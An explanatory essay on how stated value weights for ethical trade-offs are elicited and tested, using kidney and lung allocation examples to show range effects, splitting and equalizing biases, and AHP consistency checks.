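# Whether stated value weights for ethical trade-offs stay stable and match actual decisions

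## What a value weight is and what would show it to be reliable

A value weight is a number for how much one consideration counts against the others in a decision. Health agencies, and more recently designers of AI systems, collect these weights from people with a stake in a decision and use them to settle cases where the considerations conflict. For example, a transplant service may have to choose between a patient who would live longer with a new kidney and one who has waited longer for it. With weights for life expectancy and waiting time, the service can calculate a score for each patient and compare them. How far anyone should rely on such weights depends on whether the people who supplied them would give the same numbers again, and whether they would act on those numbers if the choice were theirs.

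### The weighted sum

The morally relevant features on which the options differ are the attributes of the decision. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, which Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, write in its standard form:

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is an option, xᵢ is its level on attribute i, and vᵢ(xᵢ) is the score for that level, from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The attribute's weight is wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. A person's value profile is their full set of weights.

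Suppose two patients need the one available kidney. They differ in how many years of life they would gain, how many years they have waited and how many people depend on them. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) used the ranges below when asking people to choose between fictional kidney patients.

| Attribute | Worst to best level | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
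|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 0 to 25 | 0.5 | 20 years: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.400 | 10 years: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.200 |
| Years waiting | 1 to 7 | 0.3 | 1 year: 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 7 years: 0.3 × 1 = 0.300 |
| Dependents | 0 to 3 | 0.2 | 1 person: 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067 | 1 person: 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.467 | 0.567 |

B gets the kidney because B's six extra years of waiting are worth 0.3 and A's ten extra years of life are worth 0.2. The dependents cancel out. B comes out ahead even though A would gain twice as many years of life and life-years carry the largest weight.

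As a simplification, the scores here rise in a straight line, so every year of life counts the same. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, insists that the scoring curve must come from the person whose values are being measured, because mechanical rescaling does not represent anyone's preferences. Someone who cares more about the first ten years than the next ten would score A and B closer together on life-years, so B would win by a larger margin.

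Adding the parts up also assumes mutual preferential independence, which means that how a person trades some attributes against each other does not depend on the levels of the rest. This assumption is doubtful in the kidney example, where a patient who would gain no life at all, but had waited seven years and had three dependents, would score 0.5 and outrank A.

### Why a weight belongs to a range

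The 0.5 is the value of one particular improvement, from 0 life-years gained to 25, relative to the worst-to-best improvements in waiting time and dependents. It does not mean that life-years make up half of what matters. Morton likens weights to exchange rates between currencies and calls the question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" ill-formed, because it includes no amounts. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, similarly describes a trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another.

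Dividing each weight by its range gives the exchange rates in the example. A year of life is worth 0.02, a year of waiting 0.05 and a dependent about 0.067. One year on the waiting list therefore offsets two and a half years of life. A person who gave life-years the top weight might well be surprised by that and would have a reason to revise the profile.

The range matters just as much when the set of patients changes. Suppose the service has only A and B to consider and rescales life-years to run from 10 to 20. A now scores 1 on that attribute and B scores 0. If the service keeps the old weights, A has the higher total, 0.567 to 0.367, though nothing about A, B or anyone's values has changed. To preserve the exchange rates, the service must reduce the weight on life-years in line with the smaller range. The weights become roughly 0.286, 0.429 and 0.286, and B again has the higher total,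 0.524 to 0.381.

People do not reliably make this adjustment. In two experiments, Fischer (1995) found that weights did not change with the range when people rated importance. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) reports that participants adjusted their weights too little under both methods it tested.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ allocation in the United States, ran into a version of this problem in early 2022, when it asked 431 people to compare kidney attributes in pairs. One profile was "a very nearby candidate", and the question at first specified only that end of the distance range. According to *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022), the organisers changed the description four days after the exercise opened, telling participants to assume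 that the other candidate was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight.

### From decision analysis to AI systems

The method comes from multiattribute value theory, a branch of decision analysis, and the usual reference for the additive form is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 work. The method's best-developed use in medicine is probably the American system for allocating lungs, which gives every candidate a composite score for each organ offer. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), lists the weights in its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Survival on the waiting list, survival after transplant and patient access (priority for children and for people who once donated an organ) each accounted for 25 per cent of the available points. The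 biological difficulty of matching accounted for 15 per cent and the efficiency of placing the organ for 10 per cent.

The OPTN planned a similar score for kidneys. In *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, Larkin and White (2022) describe rating scales from 0 to 1, multiplied by weights based partly on the transplant community's value judgements. The weights were also to depend on simulations, expert opinion, the law and committee debate, so the published numbers would not purely reflect what people said they valued. The kidney score is on hold because HRSA announced in *Modernization in Action* that it had paused new policy work of this kind.

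Designers of AI systems took up the practice for a related reason. They want software that helps make moral decisions to reflect the values of the people affected. Boerstler and colleagues give driverless cars and the allocation of scarce medical resources as examples. Researchers survey stakeholders about such cases, usually by asking them to make many choices between two options, and build a model of their preferences to constrain the system. Boerstler and colleagues point out that almost all of these surveys question each person only once. With one round of answers, a designer cannot tell whether a person's preferences are stable over time.

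### Stated and inferred weights

A stated weight is one that a person reports when asked. The person might divide 100 points among the attributes, or might say how valuable it is to move each attribute from its worst level to its best (swing weighting). An inferred weight is estimated from the person's choices. An analyst shows the person many pairs of patients, records which patient the person gives the kidney to each time, and fits a model to find the weights that best explain the choices.

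The health economics term "stated preferences" can mislead here. *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare* describes discrete choice experiments, in which people pick between hypothetical scenarios, as drawing on "stated preferences". The resulting weights are inferred from those choices, since no participant names a number.

A person can state a weight that has no influence on what he or she does. A weight inferred from the person's choices reflects whatever influenced them, including prejudices that he or she would disown. The main reason to collect both kinds of weight is to compare them.

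### Four questions to ask of a value profile

Value weights can't be checked against outcomes the way probabilities can. Morton notes that half of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance will happen. No comparable result can confirm that life-years deserve a weight of 0.5. Morton adds that an observer can see which of two things a person prefers but not how strongly. Tests of a value profile are therefore indirect.

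One test of reliability is whether a person's judgements are consistent with each other. Suppose someone says that life-years count 1.67 times as much as waiting, and that waiting counts 1.5 times as much as dependents. Together, these answers imply that life-years count about 2.5 times as much as dependents. If the same person says four times when asked to compare the two directly, no set of weights can match all three answers.

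*Does the person give the same weights when asked again?* Suppose that a week later the person gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Patient A then scores 0.547 and patient B 0.507, so the kidney goes to A. Moving 0.1 of the weight from waiting time to life-years reverses the decision.

Reliable weights should carry over to other scenarios, because a policy will apply them to patients the survey didn't describe. Those patients' characteristics may span narrower ranges or be described in different words.

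*Do they predict decisions?* Someone with the original profile, shown A and B, ought to choose B.

A good result on one of these questions is little evidence of a good result on the others. For instance, a respondent could invent coherent weights on the spot and might forget them by the following week. Two ratios are enough to determine three weights, so if a procedure asks for only two, the answers cannot conflict. If it asks for more, the respondent can work out the later answers from the earlier ones.

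A stable weight can even be a sign of failure, because the exchange rate is what should stay the same. A person who gives life-years a weight of 0.5 whatever the range will look perfectly consistent from one session to the next. But half the total weight on a range of 25 years expresses a different value from half on a range of ten, and a policy that uses the constant number will repeat the mistake that gave the kidney to A above.

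Successful prediction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because different weights can predict the same choice. Equal weights of one third would also favour B for the kidney, as would any profile in which life-years weigh less than two and a half times as much as waiting. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked 407 people, most of them students, to use five methods to weight the attributes of jobs they were considering. All five methods ranked the same job first for 69 per cent of them, even though the weights differed between methods. Only cases in which rival profiles favour different options can show which profile is right.

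### When weights and decisions disagree

Suppose the person who stated weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 looks at the two patients and gives the kidney to A. One explanation is that the stated weights were wrong. The person may have been thinking about the importance of a long life in general, without picturing a range of 25 years. If they were asked again with that range in mind, their stated weights might match their choice.

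When a person's decision doesn't match their stated weights, the decision could equally be the mistake. People choose hastily or misread a case, and some would change their choice on reflection. In these cases, the mismatch doesn't count against the weights. Morton describes the method's purpose as helping people explore a problem and reach a considered decision, and weights that always matched a person's unaided choices could never be used to correct one.

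A person's weights may also appear to change because of a fault in the model fitted to their answers. Boerstler and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by simulating a decision-maker who always followed the same rule. The rule gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longer and broke ties by number of elderly dependents, then life gained, obesity and working hours, in that order. The team applied it without error to the cases their participants had seen and fitted separate models to different batches of the answers. On average, the models agreed on only about 89 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. A researcher who saw that figure for a real person could easily mistake it for a change of mind.

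Lung allocation shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. In *The Continuous Distribution Model*, a talk for transplant professionals, Farr (2022) said that an analysis of the older lung policy had found that proximity between donor and recipient accounted for 81 per cent of the score. In the composite score that replaced that policy, placement efficiency got 10 per cent. The people who wrote the old rules may have cared more about distance than anyone later wished to say, or the rules may have expressed their values poorly. But Farr also explained that the old system sorted candidates by hard geographic boundaries. A weighted sum fitted to such a system would probably exaggerate the importance of distance, so the model may well explain the gap, though Farr gave the figure without the calculation behind it.

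Practice departed from the weights again under the new score. In October 2025 HRSA reported that more lungs were going to patients outside the official order, and that the rise coincided with the score's introduction in 2023. Such departures could mean that the decisions need correcting or that the weights are wrong. The OPTN proposes to change the weights, raising placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent and reducing the others in proportion. Some of the changes are already in force under an emergency action. HRSA's list of expected effects includes shorter travel, simpler logistics and better compliance, but not a new judgement about how much distance should count against survival.

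## Asking people directly for weights

The weight people state depends a good deal on the question they are asked. An analyst can ask only how important an attribute is, or can name amounts and ask how much of one thing would make up for another.

### Five ways to put the question

Direct rating is the simplest method. The respondent scores the importance of each attribute, often from 1 to 5, and the analyst divides each score by the total. Scores of 5 for life-years, 3 for waiting and 2 for dependents would give the kidney profile of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A survey with n attributes needs only n questions. *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare* rates the method as very simple and cheap, but with the highest risk of bias of any method it lists. One weakness is that a respondent can give every attribute a 5, which produces equal weights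 without requiring any choice between attributes.

Dividing 100 points makes that harder, since each point given to waiting time has to be taken from something else. Each weight is the number of points divided by 100. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) also used this method to study the standing instructions that developers give to chatbots. Participants divided 100 points among principles of socially beneficial AI to assess the instructions' benefits, and did the same for the risks.

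Neither method requires mentioning amounts. In *Prioritisation of food-borne parasites in Europe, 2016*, workshop participants divided 100 points among criteria without considering the criteria's levels. The organisers also collected swing weights from the same people to see whether the method made a difference.

SMART, the simple multiattribute rating technique, dates from a 1977 paper by the psychologist Ward Edwards. The respondent ranks the attributes by importance, gives the lowest 10 points and scores the others relative to it. If dependents get 10, waiting 15 and life-years 25, dividing by the total of 50 gives weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The advantage is that the scores are explicit ratios, so an interviewer can ask whether the respondent meant that life-years count two and a half times as much as dependents. Edwards and Barron later stressed that the comparison must refer to the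 ranges of the attributes, which the original procedure had not made clear.

Swing weighting has the ranges built in. The respondent imagines a patient at the worst level of everything, who would gain no life, has waited one year and has no dependents. The interviewer asks which one attribute the respondent would most like to move to its best level. Suppose it is life-years, from 0 to 25. That swing gets 100 points. The respondent then picks the next most valuable swing and scores it against the 100, and so on down the list. If waiting gets 60 and dependents 40, the weights follow from

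wᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

where sᵢ is the number of points for attribute i. The total is 200, so life-years get 100/200 = 0.5, waiting 60/200 = 0.3 and dependents 40/200 = 0.2. The 60 has a definite meaning: six more years of waiting are worth 60 per cent as much as 25 more years of life.

In the trade-off method, which comes from Keeney and Raiffa, the respondent gives no points at all. The interviewer describes two patients who differ on two attributes and asks for the amount that would make them equal. One patient would gain five years of life and has waited seven years. The other has waited one year. How many years would the second patient have to gain for the two to have an equal claim? If the answer is 20, the two scores must match:

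w(life) × 0.2 + w(waiting) × 1 = w(life) × 0.8 + w(waiting) × 0

So waiting has 0.6 times the weight of life-years. A second question might compare three dependents with none, again giving the first patient five years of life. If the answer is 15 years, dependents have 0.4 times the weight of life-years. Since the weights add up to 1, they are 0.5 for life-years, 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for dependents.

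A strong argument for this method is that people have to say what they would give up in years rather than points. But calculating the weights requires the scoring curve for life-years as well as people's answers. If the score rose with the square root of the years gained, so that early years counted for more, the same two answers would give weights of about 0.56, 0.25 and 0.18.

The questions are also hard. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found that 35 of 373 people gave trade-off answers implying that one of their own attributes was worth nothing. Such a person might rate a job with the highest salary and the worst career prospects no better than a job with the lowest salary and the same prospects.

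Even people who cope with the questions give different answers depending on which attribute they have to adjust. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) asked 336 people about renting an apartment, using three attributes: rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. In one set of questions, people adjusted their most important attribute until it matched a change from worst to best in each of the others. In the other set, they adjusted each of the other attributes to match a change from worst to best in the least important one. Consistent answers would have produced identical weights, but the average weight of the attribute ranked second in importance was 0.272 in the first set and 0.331 in the second. Sun and colleagues put the gap down to anchoring, in which people start from the worst level and stop adjusting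 too soon. They recommend asking in both directions and fitting one set of weights to all the answers. The fitted weights for the second-ranked attribute fell between the two averages, but this can't show that they are more accurate, because nobody knows these people's true weights.

### When the range changes

Swing points clearly show how the weights should change when every candidate for the kidney would gain between 10 and 20 years. The life-years swing then covers 10 years instead of 25, so it is worth 40 points on the old scale if each year counts the same. Points of 40, 60 and 40 give the weights of 0.286, 0.429 and 0.286. With these weights the kidney still goes to B, who has waited longer, whereas the unadjusted weights would give it to A. A new swing interview would produce the same weights, with 100 points for waiting and about 67 for each of the other two.

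Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the general rule. If one attribute's range changes by a factor T, measured in value, its weight should change from w to

w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

With T = 0.4 and w = 0.5, this gives 0.286. They then tested whether people follow the rule. Twenty students used SMART to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for a natural gas plant, then did so again after the range of one attribute changed. The instructions told the students to take the ranges into account. Only one of the 40 revised weights was correct. Nineteen moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and five did not change.

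The second experiment gave students a very simple task. The experimenter had assigned a weight of two-thirds to a car's fuel economy and one-third to its heaviness, then doubled every car's miles per gallon and asked what the weights should now be. The correct answer is 0.8 for fuel economy and 0.2 for heaviness. Of 34 students, 24 said that the weights should not change, and five answered correctly. Another 35 students got instructions explaining that the weights had to change, but only seven of them moved the weights in the right direction.

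Despite the errors in the first experiment, the students' weights gave the same best option as the correct weights in 37 of the 40 cases. But the correct changes in that experiment were mostly small, whereas the weight on life-years in the kidney example has to fall by more than 0.2.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that people fail to adjust their weights to an attribute's range because they treat "importance" as a lasting property of the attribute, as when someone says that money always matters most. They proposed either dropping the word or assuming that people already have a plausible range in mind and defining the scores over that range. Von Nitzsch and Weber's 1993 paper, *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, counts against the second remedy, because weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights for other ranges.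 It also reports that people adjusted their weights even less when they stated ratios directly, as in SMART, than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression.

Swing weighting does better but does not solve the problem. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) tested swing weights and trade-off weights as well as the direct ratings that ignored the range. The swing and trade-off weights did respond to the range, but by less than they should have. In a close case, the size of that shortfall can change the decision. With life-years running from 10 to 20, B wins only if the respondent cuts the life-years swing from 100 points to below 60, more than two-thirds of the way to the correct 40. A respondent who cuts it only to 70 has adjusted for the range but still gives the kidney to A.

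### When the list changes

The weights also depend on how the analyst divides the attributes. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988), people weighted three objectives described using three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives described in more detail got more weight. This splitting bias appeared with several methods, but was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from people's judgements of whole options.

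*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) proposes an explanation in which people start by giving every item on the list the same weight, then adjust too little towards what they actually think. This explanation fitted the weights that employees of an electric utility gave to environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the system.

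In the kidney example, suppose a respondent's real weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the weights they state are only halfway between equal weights and these. Suppose the analyst then replaces "dependents" with two attributes, the number of people who rely on the patient's income and the number who rely on the patient's care, and the respondent thinks each deserves 0.1.

| | Real view | Stated, three attributes | Stated, dependents split in two |
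|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.375 |
| Years waiting | 0.3 | 0.317 | 0.275 |
| Dependents, in total | 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.350 |

Dependents now carry more weight than waiting time, though the respondent's views have not changed. This can change who gets the kidney. Suppose patient C would gain ten years of life, the same as B, but has waited only three years and has three people who rely on them for both income and care. B has one such person. C's advantage on dependents and B's advantage on waiting are each two-thirds of the range, so the result depends on which attribute has more weight. B gets the kidney under the respondent's real view and with three attributes, but C gets it with four. Whoever writes a list of ethical values therefore has some control over the result. A survey that lists privacy once and fairness under three headings will probably make its respondents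 appear to care a lot about fairness.

The table also shows a second error, because the stated weights are closer together than the real ones even before the split. This is equalizing bias, the tendency to give different attributes the same weight. In *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021) compared weighting methods on 146 students choosing a form of public transport. Point allocation, SMART and swing weighting showed more of this bias than two methods that compare attributes in pairs. The bias shrank in every method when the students weighted groups of attributes first and then the attributes within each group.

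Grouping would help in the example. If the respondent first weights life-years, waiting and dependents, and only then divides the dependents' weight between income and care, that weight stays at 0.267. But the grouping itself has to be neutral. If the analyst puts life-years and waiting under "the patient" and dependents under "the family", the respondent starts from a half for each heading, and moving halfway towards 0.2 puts the dependents' weight at 0.35 again.

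It is less certain how well this describes individual respondents. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the early experiments averaged over large groups, and that averages drift towards equal weights whatever the individuals do. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, reports a later experiment that looked at individuals. Their weights changed when an attribute was split in two, but the combined weight of the parts could be lower or higher than that of the whole attribute.

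Pöyhönen's explanation is that people use the numbers mainly to show the order of the attributes. The arithmetic of ranks is enough to produce both effects. SMARTER, a shortened form of SMART, uses nothing but the ranking, and with n attributes the one in place i gets

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

Three ranked attributes get weights of 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111, and four get 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. Splitting an attribute can therefore change its total weight even when the respondent is perfectly consistent. If dependents is split, its two halves rank third and fourth, and its total weight rises from 0.111 to 0.208. If life-years is split into two halves worth 0.25 each, both rank behind waiting, which is worth 0.3, and the total weight for life-years falls from 0.611 to 0.417.

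### The same people, five methods

If people mostly report an order, their weights should shift with the numbers a method presents. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found roughly this when they compared five methods for weighting the attributes of jobs: direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, the trade-off method and the analytic hierarchy process, which compares attributes in pairs. Each participant thought of three jobs and chose two to five attributes, and the methods came in random order. The five methods gave the same top job for 69 per cent of participants and the same full ranking for 56 per cent.

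Direct rating, swing weighting and the trade-off method produced similar ratios between attribute weights, while SMART and the pairwise method produced larger ones. Among people who weighted five attributes, the heaviest attribute had on average 3.5 times the weight of the lightest under swing weighting and 6.2 times under SMART.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute these differences to people answering from a limited set of numbers. In swing weighting, 62 per cent of participants used only multiples of ten, as did 44 per cent in SMART. Almost everyone stayed between 10 and 100. The pairwise comparisons support this explanation, because people chose the phrase "strongly more important" about as often when it stood for a ratio of 2.33 as when it stood for 5.

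SMART, which starts at 10, and swing weighting, which starts at 100, will then produce different weights from the same opinion. In Pöyhönen's example, a person gives four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 points in SMART, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 in swing weighting. The order is the same, but the top attribute has seven times the weight of the bottom one in SMART and about 1.4 times in swing weighting. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, found the same contrast among students, with SMART giving more weight than swing weighting to the most important attributes and less to the least important.

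Suppose that person's top two attributes are life-years gained and time spent waiting. Patient A would gain 20 years and has waited one year. Patient D would gain 10 years and has waited four, but is otherwise like A. A's lead on life-years is 0.4 of the range, and D's lead on waiting is 0.5. If life-years get 70 points and waiting gets 40, A wins by 28 to 20, but if they get 100 and 90, D wins by 45 to 40.

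The figure of 69 per cent is only partly reassuring, because these people were comparing three jobs they had thought of themselves, and one job may often have been the clear favourite. A transplant policy also has to settle close cases, where the difference between a weight ratio of 1.75 and one of 1.11 matters most. Asking the participants which result they preferred would not have helped much either, since their average satisfaction with the final scores ranged only from 2.43 for direct rating to 2.76 for the trade-off method, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

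The weights professionals give can also depend on the method used to ask for them. In *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, Fedyaeva and colleagues asked 25 Russian health-care decision-makers to weight ten criteria for judging drugs for rare diseases. The criteria ranked differently under direct rating than under swing weighting.

The choice of method appears to matter less for a group's average. In *Does technique matter*, van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014) had 60 students weight 14 criteria for paying for new treatments, each using a five-point scale and one other method. Average weights from the two methods correlated at 0.71 to 0.97, but the correlations within individuals were only 0.43 to 0.66. Van Til and colleagues conclude that the method makes a negligible difference to group decisions. That conclusion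 is probably too strong, because averaging pulls weights together and would hide disagreement between methods as readily as disagreement between people. The individual correlations are the relevant ones for an AI system meant to follow one person's values.

### Choosing a method for ethical attributes

Swing weighting is the best default for ethical attributes. Its questions state both ends of each attribute's range, Fischer's results show that people respond at least partly to those ranges, and weighting three attributes takes only about four judgements. *Appraising patient preference methods for decision-making in the medical product lifecycle* also ranks swing weighting first among the methods it assessed, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the ranking depends partly on how often researchers had published with each method.

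Swing weighting also makes questions about values easier to answer honestly. *Developing Responsive Indicators of Indigenous Community Health* observes that calling one part of a community's health more important than another can come across as neglecting the rest. With swing weighting, a respondent can rank a small improvement in fairness below a large gain in survival without saying that fairness matters less than life.

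The trade-off method is better as a check than as the main source of weights. Once a respondent has given 100, 60 and 40 points, the interviewer can ask about the patient who has waited seven years and see whether the answer is near 20. Direct rating and point allocation can show which attributes people care about, but researchers should not use them to settle trade-offs, because nobody can say what amounts of each attribute the numbers refer to.

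An analyst can look for signs of each of these failures. The figures here are for the respondent who gave 100, 60 and 40 points.

| Failure | How to check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the range | Narrow life-years to 10 to 20 and ask again | The weight stays near 0.5 instead of falling to about 0.29 |
| Splitting bias | List dependents as two attributes | The two parts add up to much more or less than 0.2 |
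| Equalizing bias | Add an attribute that the respondent calls trivial | It gets close to a quarter of the total weight |
| Numbers that show only the order | Ask once starting from 100 and once from 10 | The order stays the same but the ratios change |
| Adjusting too little in trade-offs | Ask in both directions | The middle attribute's weight depends on the direction |

An interviewer who finds one of these signs can show the respondent the conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. Pöyhönen regards such exchanges as essential and reports a small experiment in which learning more about the method reduced the biases. Most of the evidence comes from students weighing jobs, apartments and transport with nobody to question their answers, so a careful interview about kidneys might well give better results. A questionnaire that people fill in alone lacks this safeguard, and Pöyhönen warns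 that it closely resembles the experiments in which the biases appeared.

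## Comparing values in pairs and checking for inconsistency

A questionnaire can recover part of that safeguard by asking more questions than the weights require, because software can then detect contradictions without an interviewer. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977, works this way. Respondents compare every attribute with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 questions for n attributes, or three for the three kidney attributes used here and 28 for the eight in the OPTN's 2022 exercise. Huang and Brunelli (2026), in *Pivot-Linked Elicitation*, say the extra questions make the results more stable and let the analyst estimate how consistent the judgements are.

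### From comparisons to weights

The respondent says which of two attributes matters more and by how much, on a scale where 1 means equal importance, 3 moderate, 5 strong, 7 very strong and 9 extreme. Even numbers are for judgements in between. The method treats each number as a ratio between two weights.

Suppose a respondent compares improvements from the worst level to the best, as in swing weighting. They say that life-years count 3 times as much as waiting, waiting counts 3 times as much as dependents, and life-years count twice as much as dependents. The analyst puts these answers in a reciprocal matrix, which also includes the inverse of each answer, so waiting counts a third as much as life-years.

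| | Life-years | Waiting | Dependents | Row geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.817 | 0.54 |
| Waiting | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| Dependents | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.16 |

The simplest way to get the weights is to divide each row's geometric mean by the sum of the geometric means. For life-years, that is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 2, or 1.817, divided by 3.367.

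Saaty's own method uses the principal eigenvector of the matrix A, which is the set of weights w that satisfies

Aw = λw

for the largest possible number λ, written λmax. Multiplying the matrix by these weights gives the same weights back, all scaled up by λmax. With three attributes, the two methods always agree. With more, they differ only slightly if the answers are nearly consistent. In a five-item example from Korhonen (2008), in *Setting "Condition of Order Preservation" Requirements for the Priority Vector Estimate*, the largest weight was 0.426 by the eigenvector and 0.424 by a regression equivalent to using geometric means.

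The answers are consistent if the ratios multiply correctly. Here they don't, because 3 × 3 implies that life-years count 9 times as much as dependents, and the respondent said 2. Saaty's consistency index measures the mismatch using λmax, which equals n when all the answers fit together and is larger when they don't:

CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1)

For three attributes, λmax = 1 + t + 1/t, where t is the cube root of the implied ratio divided by the stated one. The cube root of 9/2 is 1.651, so λmax is 3.257 and the consistency index is 0.128. The consistency ratio divides this index by the average index for matrices filled in at random. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices in Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) gives that average as 0.58 for three items, so the ratio is about 0.22. Saaty's rule is to accept a ratio of 0.10 or less, so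 this respondent should review the answers.

The conflict affects who gets the kidney. Patient A ranks above patient B only if life-years have more than 2.5 times the weight of waiting. When asked directly, the respondent gave a ratio of 3, which would give the kidney to A. But the calculation also uses the two answers about dependents, which together imply that life-years count for less than waiting. This lowers the ratio to 1.82, so the kidney goes to B.

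### Conflicting strengths and cycles

This respondent ranks life-years first, waiting second and dependents third, and is inconsistent only about how much more one counts than another. Another respondent might say that life-years count twice as much as waiting, waiting twice as much as dependents, and dependents twice as much as life-years. These answers form a cycle, so no order of importance fits them.

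Each row of the matrix now contains a 1, a 2 and a 1/2, which multiply to 1, so all three weights are one third. A person who called every pair equally important would get the same weights. Only the consistency ratio distinguishes conflicting preferences from indifference here. It is about 0.43 for the person with the cycle and 0 for the indifferent person.

Obata and Shiraishi attribute such cycles to slips of attention, ambiguity or noise, though a conflict between moral principles could also produce one. An analyst would want to know about a cycle whatever its cause, but the consistency ratio doesn't reliably detect them. It measures the size of the mismatch, so a cycle of weak preferences can pass. If the respondent can give fractions and rates each value 1.2 times as important as the next, the ratio is only 0.03.

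Adding attributes can also hide a cycle. Suppose a respondent compares eight attributes, has the same cycle of 2s among three of them, and calls every other pair equal. The consistency ratio falls from 0.43 to about 0.02. *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that indices based on averages take every comparison into account but do not identify extremes. Waldemar Koczkodaj's index instead reports the worst conflict among any three items, so adding attributes can't lower it. Software can also check every set of three for a cycle. Eight attributes have only 56 such sets, so the check takes no noticeable time.

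### The 0.10 threshold

*Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) explains that a threshold of 0.10 accepts answers with less than a tenth of the inconsistency of a random matrix. With three attributes, the ratio a person states directly can then differ from the ratio implied by their other two answers by a factor of about 2.8. For example, if someone rates A as 3 times as important as B, and B as 3 times as important as C, the implied ratio of A to C is 9, but any direct answer from 4 to 9 passes. Nothing about moral judgement justifies this limit. According to Obata and Shiraishi, Saaty first applied 0.1 to the consistency index without any theoretical basis, then moved it to the consistency ratio. They also question whether 0.10 represents the same degree of inconsistency for matrices of different sizes.

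The scale forces some people to give inconsistent answers. Of more than 24 million possible sets of answers about four items, only 343 are perfectly consistent. Someone who believes that life-years count 9 times as much as waiting, and waiting 9 times as much as dependents, would need to answer 81 when comparing life-years with dependents. The highest answer available is 9, so this person gets a consistency ratio of about 0.48, which is worse than the cycle's.

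The usual defence of the threshold is practical. *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (2024) points out that without one, people have to decide for themselves when to revise their judgements. That is a good reason to use 0.10 as a prompt to review answers, but not as a rule for excluding people. A survey that excluded everyone above 0.10 would lose the person who wanted to answer 81 but keep the one whose judgements of eight attributes contained a hidden cycle.

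### What a low ratio can miss

*Inconsistency Ratio*, a help page for the AHP program Comparion, warns that some people are "perfectly consistent but consistently wrong". This can happen when people misunderstand the question. In a summary of its kidney committee's January meeting, the OPTN (2022) reported that some participants in an earlier exercise on lungs had confused importance with frequency. They gave low priority to past organ donors because few of them need lungs. The consistency ratio can't reveal this mistake, because someone who multiplies each attribute's importance by how often it comes up will still give ratios that are consistent with one another. The staff found the problem by contacting people with unusual results, and they changed the instructions.

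Participants can also bring in facts that the question excludes. The kidney exercise required people to assume that two candidates were equal in every other respect. Yet Larkin records that one person who favoured a child over a candidate with excellent expected survival explained that a child's transplant would probably last a long time. A score built from such answers would count survival twice, even if the answers were perfectly consistent.

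The ratio also doesn't detect when someone has ignored the range. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* (Lin, 2013) found that AHP weights respond less to ranges than swing or trade-off weights do. Ranges also help explain the 81 per cent weight on proximity in the old lung policy. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) says that this weight came from comparing a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. With less extreme distances, proximity still had the largest weight, but far below 81 per cent. The 196 participants in the lung exercise gave placement efficiency about 10 per cent, but that figure and the 81 per cent don't measure the same improvement.

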